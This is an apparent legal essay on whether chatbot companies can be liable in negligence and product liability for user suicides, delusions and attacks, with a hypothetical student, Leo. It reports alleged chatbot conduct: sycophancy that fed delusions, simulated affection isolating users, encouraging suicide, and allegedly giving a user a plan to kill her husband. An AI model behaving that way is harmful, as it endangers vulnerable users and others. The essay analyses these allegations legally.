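Months of simulated affection probably do not create a special relationship by themselves, because courts do not usually hold even close friends or lovers liable for failing to prevent a suicide. But unlike a friend or lover, a chatbot company designs and sells the affection and can study its effects on users. These facts are better evidence that the company created a risk than that it had a special relationship with the user.

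Stored memory gives a company knowledge about individual users, but after *Nally*, knowledge alone is not enough to create a duty to protect. That knowledge matters more to whether the company breached a duty. If a company uses its record of a user's bereavement to make its chatbot more engaging, it will have trouble explaining why it could not use the same information to make the chatbot more careful.

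A promise of help is a more reliable basis for a duty. In California and Florida, someone who undertakes to protect others, even for free, must do so with reasonable care. The plaintiff generally has to show that the careless performance increased the risk or that someone relied on the promise. In *Clay Electric v. Johnson* (2003), a truck hit a boy who was walking to his school bus in the dark, near a street light that was out. The Florida Supreme Court held that the electricity cooperative that maintained the lights could owe him a duty.

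OpenAI made a promise of this kind on May 7, 2026, when it introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature described by Rinkerman. An adult user nominates a friend, relative or caregiver, and OpenAI may notify that person if its software and trained reviewers detect talk of self-harm that raises "a serious safety concern". Suppose Leo had nominated his sister, and she had stopped phoning him every evening because she expected an alert. If a reviewer carelessly dismissed his message on day 58, his family could argue that she had relied on OpenAI and that Leo was less safe as a result.

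OpenAI would answer that it said only that it "may" notify the contact and never promised to catch every message. Courts do limit these duties to what the defendant undertook to do, so a family whose relative never turned on the feature would have a weak claim. Similarly, a company whose chatbot shows a crisis line number has not promised that anyone is monitoring the conversation.

Reliance could also be a problem for claims about chatbots that pose as therapists. Conway pointed out that Garcia had not specifically alleged that Sewell believed the app's therapist characters were licensed. If he knew the "therapist" was fictional, he could hardly have relied on its professional duty.

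### When the user harms someone else

Victims of a user's attack usually have no agreement with the chatbot company, so they cannot easily base a duty of care on a relationship with it. They have to argue that the company created a risk to the public, or that its relationship with the user obliged it to control the user or warn others.

In the Florida State University case brought by a victim's widow, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plan, Law360 reports. That argument may not help the company much on duty. If the judge follows Conway's reading of McCain, duty depends on whether OpenAI created a general risk to others, and a jury can consider later what the company should have known about this gunman. OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn is stronger against a claim that it kept silent than it would be if the widow can prove that ChatGPT's replies helped him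 prepare.

A survivor of the same shooting filed a second federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). No ruling on duty has been reported in either case.

The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting concern Jesse Van Rootselaar, whose account OpenAI banned in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police and decided not to, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Van Rootselaar opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people and then herself. Sam Altman later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted law enforcement, but an apology does not establish a legal duty.

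Bond reports that families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April and that 30 complaints followed in September. The province of British Columbia sued in October. The victims and families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

OpenAI first asked the federal court to send the cases to Canada. It argued that they involve British Columbia's police, schools, mental health care and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the judge agrees, the cases will leave the U.S. court without a ruling on whether OpenAI owed a duty of care.

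In a separate motion to dismiss a school shooting lawsuit, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn police, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. OpenAI filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on December 7. The company denies having the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. It also says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

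In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he did. The Supreme Court of California held that the county had no duty to warn local parents because he had not threatened an identifiable person. If Van Rootselaar described violence without naming a target, even a therapist might have owed the victims no duty to warn. The plaintiffs could answer that one call to the police would have been far simpler than warning a whole neighbourhood. They could also drop the comparison with therapists and argue that ChatGPT increased the danger.

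OpenAI's 1,800 refusals may help it argue that it did not breach its duty, since they suggest that its safeguards often worked. But they also make it harder for the company to say it had little reason to worry about her.

In the latest ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal most of the shooter's conversations quoted in the court papers, a decision that The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) also covers. She allowed narrow redactions, including for details about making weapons, and left the complete logs for a later decision. She did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty, and no ruling on the company's motion to dismiss had been reported by December 8.

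A suit by a stalking victim comes closer to Tarasoff's facts, because OpenAI allegedly knew who was in danger. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes the complaint. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that GPT-4o convinced her former boyfriend that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. She also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated his account, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day even though his chats named people he was stalking.

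Doe reported him to OpenAI that November. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised appropriate action and then did nothing. According to the complaint, police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

One of Doe's claims is negligent entrustment, the rule that makes a person liable for lending a car to someone he knows is drunk. The rule may suit a chatbot better than a car in one respect, because OpenAI could have closed the account at any time, while a lender loses control of the car once the driver pulls away. The claim still requires the court to treat access to software like the loan of a dangerous object.

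OpenAI's alleged promise could also support a voluntary duty if Doe relied on it, for example by not seeking other protection. But Eugene Volokh, a law professor, doubts most of her claims because she appears to be suing over emotional distress without physical injury, which negligence law covers only in narrow circumstances. The Tumbler Ridge families suffered the gravest kind of harm, but they face a different obstacle because it is unclear whether anyone could have identified the victims in advance.

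Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" to kill him. If that is true, the plaintiff has less need to rely on Tarasoff, because a chatbot that helps plan an attack on a named person has done much more than fail to warn.

### What would a wide duty cost?

A duty to detect dangerous users would encourage companies to read more private conversations. OpenAI already has people who do this, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes them as a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. One former reader felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. A larger team might catch more emergencies, but it would also read many more confessions from people who were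 never going to hurt anyone.

False alarms would also do harm, because an unexpected police visit can frighten or endanger someone in distress. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer imminent threats against others to the police but was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. A court could reasonably treat the two situations differently, because someone threatened by a user has not chosen to confide in the chatbot and may have no other protection.

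Fear of liability might also lead companies to end any conversation about suicide. Someone who had finally disclosed suicidal thoughts, even to a machine, would then get a refusal, and some users would go elsewhere. OpenAI says that after a series of safer replies, the Tumbler Ridge shooter complained about the new version and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its safeguards worked, but its account illustrates how one company's caution may only move a dangerous user to a competitor.

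Therapists raised similar objections in Tarasoff, arguing that nobody can reliably predict violence and that patients would stop confiding in them. The court answered that therapists had to exercise only the reasonable skill of their profession, not predict perfectly, and that confidentiality had to yield when disclosure was necessary to prevent danger to others. This answer is less convincing for a company with hundreds of millions of users and no professional standard for assessing them. It would be more convincing if companies agreed on how to assess risk and measured how often their assessments were wrong.

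Much of the burden of a duty of care comes from requiring companies to alert outsiders. A duty covering only the chatbot's own behaviour would be lighter and less intrusive. It would also do more for users who become isolated over several months and never send an alarming message. But it would not have required OpenAI to tell the police about Van Rootselaar or to warn Jane Doe, and both cases depend on what OpenAI's employees did after reviewing an account.

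*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that legislators should impose a duty of care instead of relying on companies' voluntary commitments. Legislators could also specify in advance when a company must contact someone outside the conversation, whereas a jury can only decide afterwards that the company should have done so.

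## Can the way a chatbot behaves over weeks be a design defect?

Under strict product liability, families would not have to prove that a chatbot company was careless. But strict product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. In California a judge decides whether it is a product, and as of early December 2026 no ruling on this had been reported in the coordinated San Francisco cases.

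Families who win that argument still have to identify a defect. Ray Barker's expert could point to the place on the loader where the outriggers should have been. A chatbot may isolate someone over three months without writing any single reply that an expert could call defective. Any defect would then have to lie in how the product behaves over time.

### Is a chatbot a product?

The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption, and it excludes services. Electricity and some other things also count as products when they are distributed and used in a way similar enough to tangible personal property.

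Courts have also been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to pick wild ones, ate them and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the physical book might be a product but the information in it was not. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might be more like a chart, but only in passing, since the case did not involve software.

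*Winter* would help a chatbot company most if a user had relied on one wrong answer about mushrooms. It applies less well to months of conversation. Every reader of the encyclopedia in that case got the same text, whereas a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has already told it, and the company designs the system that adapts those replies.

In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court declined to treat social media platforms as products, partly because their algorithms gave each user a different experience. Young users and their parents had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over addiction and the harms they blamed on it. Kuhl dismissed all four product liability claims at the demurrer stage but let an ordinary negligence claim continue. She reasoned that product liability grew up around mass-produced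 goods that are the same for every buyer. She also reasoned that a jury has to know what a product is for before it can judge the design, and people use social media for many purposes, such as seeing pictures of their grandchildren or finding customers.

OpenAI could use all of this reasoning, since ChatGPT adapts to its users and has at least as many purposes as Facebook. But Kuhl's ruling does not bind the San Francisco judge who has the ChatGPT cases, and later in 2023 a federal judge in California instead examined the platforms feature by feature and found some of the alleged defects comparable to defects in tangible goods. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the order in Megan Garcia's case as applying the same reasoning to a chatbot.

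Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Conway, the federal judge in Garcia's case, held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She relied partly on a Florida trial court's decision about the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver. The plaintiff in that case blamed the app itself, not any idea it expressed. Garcia objected to the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide, but also to the app's design: the missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering.

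Goldman calls this line "illusory". He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, which for a chatbot is producing words. Part of Conway's reasoning supports his objection. She wrote that Sewell Setzer's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but almost anything an app displays is possible only because of its design.

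A better way to defend the distinction is to ask whether a family can describe the defect and its repair without naming an idea the chatbot must not express. A complaint about a missing age check or session limit easily passes this test. A complaint about sycophancy probably passes too, because a developer can measure how often a model agrees with users who are wrong, whatever the subject, and train it to do so less. A complaint that a character romanticised death fails the test. Complaints about a chatbot professing feelings are hard to classify, since "I love you" expresses an idea but may also result from how the company built the character. The test is unclear in those cases, but a judge could still use it to sort most of the allegations.

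### Two tests for a defective design

California has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff can use either. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect in foreseeable use, including foreseeable misuse. Under the risk-benefit test, often called the risk-utility test, jurors decide whether the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. They consider the severity and likelihood of the potential harm, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer alternative design.

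*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limits the consumer expectations test. Terri Soule said that a wheel of her Camaro broke loose in a collision and smashed the floor into her feet, badly injuring her ankles. The Supreme Court of California held that jurors should rely on consumer expectations only when everyday experience tells them how safe the product should have been. Most people know that a car should not explode while idling at a traffic light, but not how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular crash. Soule's jury should therefore have weighed risks and benefits with the help of experts. She kept her award because the court concluded that the error had not affected the result.

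Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This consumer expectations test suits an allegation that a chatbot encouraged suicide on the user's last night, because jurors don't need an expert to tell them that a chatbot shouldn't do that. The grandmother and the business owner in Kuhl's example want different things from a website, but they would agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage suicide. Everyday experience is less useful for judging months of companionship, since many people have never confided in a chatbot for weeks. A family that blames gradual isolation for the harm should therefore expect to argue about whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits.

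In California, the risk-benefit test gives plaintiffs an important advantage. Under *Barker v. Lull*, once the plaintiff shows that the design was a proximate cause of the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Justice Tobriner reasoned that manufacturers know the most about the technical choices behind their products, and so does a chatbot company that holds its own test results. But a family still has to prove that the design caused the death or breakdown, which may be the hardest part of the case.

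The Restatement (Third) generally requires a plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. California does not require this proof, and Florida's supreme court rejected the requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case. A family suing in either state would still be wise to propose a safer design, because jurors who have seen one will find it easier to call the original defective.

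### Features that matter only over time

A company chooses how to train its chatbot's model, what instructions to give it and what its memory saves, so it can change any of these and run the same test conversations again. Some developers may argue that this kind of comparison cannot work for a language model. As the National Law Review describes the argument, nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming, so there is nothing specific to redesign. But engineers can test whether a new version encourages fewer simulated users to withdraw from their families without explaining every reply.

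The plaintiffs in Kuhl's case listed 22 alternative designs, including age verification, limits on session length and blocks at certain times of day. The Raines allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The table applies these and similar proposals to five chatbot features.

| Feature | Possible alternative design | Main cost to users |
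|---|---|---|
| Memory | Reset it regularly, or save practical facts but not a profile of the user's feelings | They have to explain painful things again |
| Sycophancy | Train the model to disagree when it should, and redirect conversations that feed a delusion | Some replies seem cold, and the chatbot may wrongly treat unusual beliefs as delusions |
| Claims of feeling | Stop the chatbot from claiming to love or need the user, and check ages before allowing romantic role play | Fiction and companionship become less absorbing, and adults may have to prove their age |
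| Prompts to continue | Remove notifications and closing questions that invite more conversation | They lose some useful reminders and suggestions |
| No stopping point | Limit sessions, pause overnight, or end the conversation and refer the user to a person | Someone in distress may lose the only conversation available at that hour |

The evidence is strongest for reducing sycophancy. Plaintiffs in the coordinated cases attack ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", according to the National Law Review, and newer models show that a company can build something better, as GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o in *DelusionEval*. The experiment by Lu and colleagues undercuts the argument that a safer chatbot must be less useful, although it used jailbreak prompts rather than people who had been talking to a chatbot for months. A company could also overcorrect, as may have happened with Claude Haiku 4.5,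 which told a simulated user to step away too early.

Profiles stored in memory made some models more sycophantic but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. A company could therefore argue that better training can prevent sycophancy without removing memory. A plaintiff who used an older model could reply that the company should have limited memory until it had fixed the sycophancy.

The main evidence for treating a chatbot's claims of feeling as a design defect is the link between romantic messages and longer conversations in the chat logs, but those logs came from 19 users who reported harm, and they cannot represent everyone who enjoys a fictional romance. Reminding users that the chatbot is software might not be enough to prevent harm, since Jonathan Gavalas allegedly fell into a delusion even though, according to Google, Gemini had told him it was an AI.

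Session limits would have affected Adam Raine, who allegedly talked to ChatGPT for hours a day, and they would address the problem that some models' safeguards weaken in long conversations. But many conversations in the chat logs were short, and a user who reaches a limit can open a new chat with the same memory. If a model's drift depends mostly on the user's latest message, as Lu and colleagues found, redirecting an emotional conversation may work better than limiting its length.

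Referring users to a person could help those in danger that a chatbot cannot manage, and OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature shows that this is technically possible. The feature requires reviewers and reduces the user's privacy. Age checks might have helped Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Mathias Habib, who were all under 17, but not Zane Shamblin, who was 23. Prompts to continue the conversation have the least direct evidence behind them, although a jury in 2026 found social media companies liable in a case about similar features.

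### One comparison in full

Suppose that the chatbot used by Leo, the invented student, saves a profile of his feelings, which records that nobody listens to him, that nights are difficult and that he trusts the chatbot more than his friends. The software adds this profile to the model's input whenever he starts a new chat. After his death, his parents propose a different memory design, which would have saved his course and exam dates but not the emotional profile. Once he showed signs of despair, it would also have kept a short safety note so that the warning carried over to later chats.

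Under *Barker*, jurors would first consider the gravity of the danger, here death, and then its likelihood. The chance that any one user will die is very small, and only the additional risk from the emotional profile counts against the design. Research shows that such profiles can make some models more agreeable, but nobody has measured how many deaths or breakdowns result.

Feasibility favours Leo's parents, because the software already selects what to save, and OpenAI announced in 2026 that ChatGPT could carry safety notes between conversations. A family suing over a death in 2024 would have a harder case, because a jury judges the design by what was feasible when the company distributed the product. The alternative would probably cost little compared with running the model. Its main disadvantage is that it would make the chatbot less useful to other users. A widow who talks to it every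 evening might have to tell it about her husband's death again and again, and some people might cope less well without a confidant that remembered them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a million users have long emotional conversations with a chatbot, and the emotional profile causes 30 serious injuries in one year. The alternative would prevent 20 of them but cause 5 other injuries among people who had relied on the chatbot's memory. A jury would probably find the original design defective, because the alternative would result in 15 fewer injuries in return for users sometimes having to repeat themselves. If the alternative caused 20 injuries instead of 5, it would be no safer than the original.

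No company has published the real figures, so the burden of proof could decide the case. Leo's parents might prove that the profile contributed to his death, but the jurors might be unable to tell whether the alternative would have caused 5 injuries or 20. In California, the company would then lose because it had not proved that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks. Under the Restatement, the parents would lose because they had not proved that the alternative was safer. California's rule therefore gives a company a good reason to compare the two designs before anyone sues.

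### Can a warning reach someone who is already absorbed?

A product can also be defective because it came without an adequate warning. According to Groban, a plaintiff in California must prove that the manufacturer knew or had reason to know of the danger, had no reason to believe that users would recognise it, and failed to take reasonable care to warn them. The missing warning must also have caused the injury. In Florida, a plaintiff who did not read the label, or who already knew the risk, cannot show this.

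Garcia alleges that she would have kept her son off Character.AI and looked for other help if she had known about its dangers. The defendants replied that her complaint did not show that she usually read warnings or restricted his use of technology. Conway let the claim proceed because she knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to allege a history of heeding warnings. Goldman asks whether Garcia would have seen a warning, since it was her son who used the app.

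Sewell's mother might well not have seen a warning inside the app, but a public warning to parents and clinicians that some teenagers become dependent on the company's characters could still have reached the family. Sewell's therapist, who blamed social media, might then have asked him about chatbots.

A general warning is least likely to work on an adult who already depends on the chatbot. On day 3, Leo is studying for a statistics exam and has no reason to think a notice about emotional dependence applies to him. By day 41, he may trust the chatbot more than anyone who tells him to stop using it. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to seek help, but advice to call a crisis line doesn't warn a user that the conversation itself may be making things worse. If that advice had already failed many times, it was also unlikely to work the next time.

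The chatbot could give a more specific warning during the conversation, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it advised Sterna and colleagues' simulated user to step away. Such a warning is part of the design, because the company has to train the model to recognise when to give it. Under the Restatement, a warning does not generally excuse a company for not using a reasonable safer design.

In *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner expect failure-to-warn claims to become more important against AI companies than they have been in the social media cases, partly because courts can consider them without treating every one as a direct attack on expression. For harm from long conversations, though, these claims may be better suited to a parent who could have taken away a child's phone than to an adult user whom no warning would have persuaded.

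### What negligence adds

In *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), Kristie Carrier brings her design and failure-to-warn claims in both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims let the jury consider how the company's staff tested the model and whether managers released it despite objections. They can also survive if the judge decides that a chatbot is a service rather than a product.

The Gilead decision limits claims based on negligence alone. The plaintiffs alleged that Gilead had delayed the safer HIV drug to protect its profits on the older one. The Supreme Court of California held that even if a drug maker's duty goes beyond selling drugs free of defects, the Rowland factors justify exempting its decisions about whether and when to develop a potentially safer drug. When Gilead stopped work on the newer drug in 2004, it had compared the two in a 14-day trial with 30 people, and larger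 trials and federal approval were still years away.

A family might similarly accuse OpenAI of keeping GPT-4o in use while developing a safer model. If the family concedes that GPT-4o was not defective, it has nearly the same problem as the Gilead plaintiffs. It can avoid that problem by arguing that GPT-4o was defective because OpenAI could have designed it more safely. Some of the court's reasons also fit chatbots poorly. No American regulator has to approve a new model as the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug, and a company can test a change to a chatbot much faster than it can run a clinical trial. But the court's concern about juries second-guessing research decisions applies more easily to OpenAI.

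The decision could also make negligence claims harder for OpenAI to defend against if courts accept its argument that ChatGPT is a service. Groban's doubts about negligence without a defect concern manufacturers and their products. If ChatGPT is not a product, families lose their strict liability claims, but OpenAI has a weaker argument that they must prove a defect to sue in negligence. A jury might then have to decide only whether the company acted reasonably, as happened in the social media litigation.

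### The K.G.M. verdict against Meta and YouTube

The first of the social media cases to reach a jury went to trial before Judge Kuhl in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said she had used social media compulsively since she was six. She blamed features such as infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

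On March 25, the jury found both companies liable. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors found that Meta had been negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram" and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew or should have known of a danger to minors that users would not realise, that a reasonable company would have warned of it, and that Meta's failure to warn was also a substantial factor in the harm.

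The verdict form had no question about strict liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court had been unwilling to extend product liability to social media and argues that California should now do so. The verdict shows that plaintiffs can win without that extension, but they have to prove carelessness.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube, and split the punitive damages the same way, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). Two of the 12 jurors consistently disagreed, but the plaintiff needed only nine votes.

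On June 9, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, rejecting the companies' free speech and internet immunity arguments. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, written by lawyers for social media plaintiffs, reports that she also found Meta had shown a conscious disregard for children's safety. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and that Google said YouTube would also appeal.

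K.G.M.'s claim was about how the platforms' features had affected her over many years, and the jury accepted it without her having to blame any particular video or post. This is the most useful part of the case for families suing chatbot companies, because they could make the same kind of claim about months of conversation in which no single reply looks dangerous.

But a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its words. Kuhl upheld the verdict partly because substantial evidence showed that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content that appeared there. Autoplay keeps a child watching no matter which video comes next, but memory and sycophancy harm users by changing what the chatbot writes. The jury also answered questions about a danger to minors, so someone suing over an adult's death would have to persuade jurors that a reasonable company should have protected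 adults from the same kind of design.

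## Do free speech and internet immunity block these claims?

A family could persuade a jury that a chatbot was badly designed and that the harm was foreseeable, and still lose if the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words. The First Amendment restrains only the government, but it applies to private lawsuits because a court that orders a company to pay damages for speech is using the state's power. The US Supreme Court settled this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it threw out an Alabama jury's $500,000 libel award over an advertisement in the newspaper. If publishers had to pay whenever a reader reacted badly, they would stop publishing anything risky, including much that harms nobody, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

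First Amendment protection has limits. People can sue over defamation and fraud, for example, and a state can punish incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), speech counts as incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it.

### Songs, films and games

Chatbot companies rely on decades of decisions in which courts refused to hold artists and broadcasters liable for what their audiences did. In *McCollum v. CBS*, the parents of a 19-year-old who died after listening to Ozzy Osbourne alleged that the defendants should have known the music could influence emotionally unstable listeners. The California Court of Appeal held that the First Amendment barred the suit. It reasoned that the songs, though about despair and suicide, were not a call to immediate action, and that reasonable people understand lyrics as figurative.

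In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), NBC had broadcast a television film in which girls in an institution sexually assaulted another girl. Four days later, a group of children attacked a nine-year-old on a San Francisco beach in a similar way. Her lawyer conceded that he could not prove incitement, and the Court of Appeal held that negligence was not enough without it. The court reasoned that networks would otherwise become "significantly more inhibited in the selection of controversial materials", a line that FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) quotes.

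The Court of Appeal had to distinguish NBC's case from *Weirum*, which a Los Angeles radio station had lost. The Supreme Court of California had rejected the station's free speech defence in a few sentences, reasoning that physical injury caused by words is still physical injury. The Court of Appeal said that the station had urged its listeners to race, whereas NBC had not urged anyone to do anything.

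In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), parents of three students murdered by a 14-year-old at a Kentucky school sued the makers of video games, a film and websites he had used. A federal appeals court ruled against the parents mainly on ordinary tort grounds, although concern about free speech influenced its reasoning. The court considered the boy's reaction too "idiosyncratic" for the companies to have anticipated.

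In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. It held that games communicate ideas as books and films do, and that a player's ability to affect the story does not change this. It also found that the research linking such games to aggression showed correlation rather than cause. Much of the research on chatbots and mental illness has the same weakness, but *Brown* was not a tort case, and a tort plaintiff has to prove causation only for one person.

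The leading case on the other side is *Rice v. Paladin* (1997). A man had murdered three people in Maryland after consulting a manual for contract killers, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher for aiding and abetting. A federal appeals court let the claim go forward, reasoning that detailed instructions for a crime are different from abstract talk about crime. But the publisher, which later settled, had conceded for the purposes of its motion that it intended criminals to use the book, and no chatbot company is likely to concede anything similar. *Rice* is most useful to plaintiffs who allege practical help, such as the widow suing over the Florida State University shooting, and much less useful to a family alleging that a chatbot slowly isolated someone.

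### What changes when the words answer one person?

To protect one suicidal teenager, Osbourne would have had to change the song for all his listeners, which is why judges worried that liability would make music bland. A chatbot company can change its reply to a user who has just written that he wants to die without changing its replies to anyone else. The company also knows more than the defendants in *James*, who had never heard of the boy. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages.

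The chilling effect is smaller for a chatbot than for a record, but fear of liability could still lead a company to refuse any conversation about suicide.

The Constitution can protect speech even in a private conversation. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, sought out suicidal people online, posed as one of them and encouraged two people to kill themselves, which both later did. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide but not for merely advising or encouraging one. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, however, Massachusetts's highest court upheld a young woman's conviction for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide.

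Unlike Melchert-Dinkel, who wrote his own messages, chatbot companies do not write their chatbots' replies. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, argues that the replies therefore do not express anyone's thoughts. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), he says that a developer sets rough parameters and then the chatbot is "on its own". Columbia Journalism Review's July 2026 column *Does AI have speech rights?* relies on a 2021 paper by AI researchers to argue that a language model's output is not speech because there is no communicative intent behind it.

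Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, disagree with that view. CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) describes the human choices behind a chatbot's replies. Developers select the training text, pay people to rate sample replies, write rules about what the model should refuse, and give it standing instructions. The brief compares this to ELIZA, an early chatbot that asked about other relatives when a user mentioned "my mother". Its programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote the rules but could not have known everything it would say, because its replies depended on what users typed.

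FIRE, a free speech organisation, adds that the user helps create the output and that both the developer and the user have rights in it.

The argument about human choices weakens the companies' defence, because a developer that calls a chatbot's warmth and agreeableness its own message can hardly tell a jury that it had no part in them. When OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 for being too sycophantic, it treated that behaviour as a fault to repair rather than an opinion to defend. Plaintiffs have the opposite problem, because it is awkward to attribute a chatbot's words to the company when proving fault and to nobody when discussing free speech. FIRE quotes Megan Garcia's own complaint, in which she blames the defendants' "words, what they said to Sewell through their C.AI product".

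### Why the judge in Garcia's case would not call the output speech

Character Technologies avoided the question of who was speaking by relying on its users' right to receive speech instead of its own right to speak. In her May 2025 order, Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert that right for its users. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

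The company still had to show that what its users received was speech. Its lawyers compared Character.AI's characters to those in video games. Conway asked how they were alike, and concluded that the lawyers had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media companies that remove posts. Barrett had asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to delete "hateful" content and relies on the tool to determine what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like this example, and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage".

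Goldman calls the suggestion that the chatbot's output was not speech "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", because speech is stringing words together. He thinks the sensible question was whose speech it was, and that the defendants invited the confusion by not claiming the words as their own. He is also uneasy about celebrating a listener's right to receive words that the listener was allegedly addicted to.

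FIRE objects that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the answer "might" be different for AI. It also points out that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials, or order them to leave the Tuskegee Airmen out of answers about military history. And if the output is not speech, it cannot defame anyone, yet people have sued over false statements by chatbots.

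These are good reasons not to exclude chatbot output from the First Amendment altogether, but Conway only declined to decide the question on a motion to dismiss. The parties settled before she had to return to it. FIRE's example of defamation also helps plaintiffs, because it shows that words can be speech and still lead to damages. Similarly, Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, told Bloomberg Law that calling something speech does not settle whether it is also incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. She noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide, but the Minnesota decision shows that such laws can be unconstitutional.

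Eugene Volokh doubts that emotional manipulation sets chatbots apart. He told Bloomberg Law that "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative" and that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically. He does not think a jury should decide whether that portrayal was unreasonable when the play harms almost no one in the audience. Bergman replied that it was "repugnant" to suggest that a child has a constitutional right to sexual grooming by a machine.

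Bergman's reply does not address Volokh's example, a Shakespeare play, which involves no grooming. A better answer is that a play does not respond to individual viewers. The script stays the same if a viewer decides to kill herself, and it includes no request that she return the next night. Volokh's point is much stronger for a chatbot that writes a tragic story on request than for one that tells a suicidal user his family will never understand him.

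### How judges separated design from content

Social media companies raised the same constitutional defence, along with internet immunity. Many judges rejected claims that blamed a platform for publishing other people's posts but allowed some that blamed its own design or lack of warnings, according to Mondaq.

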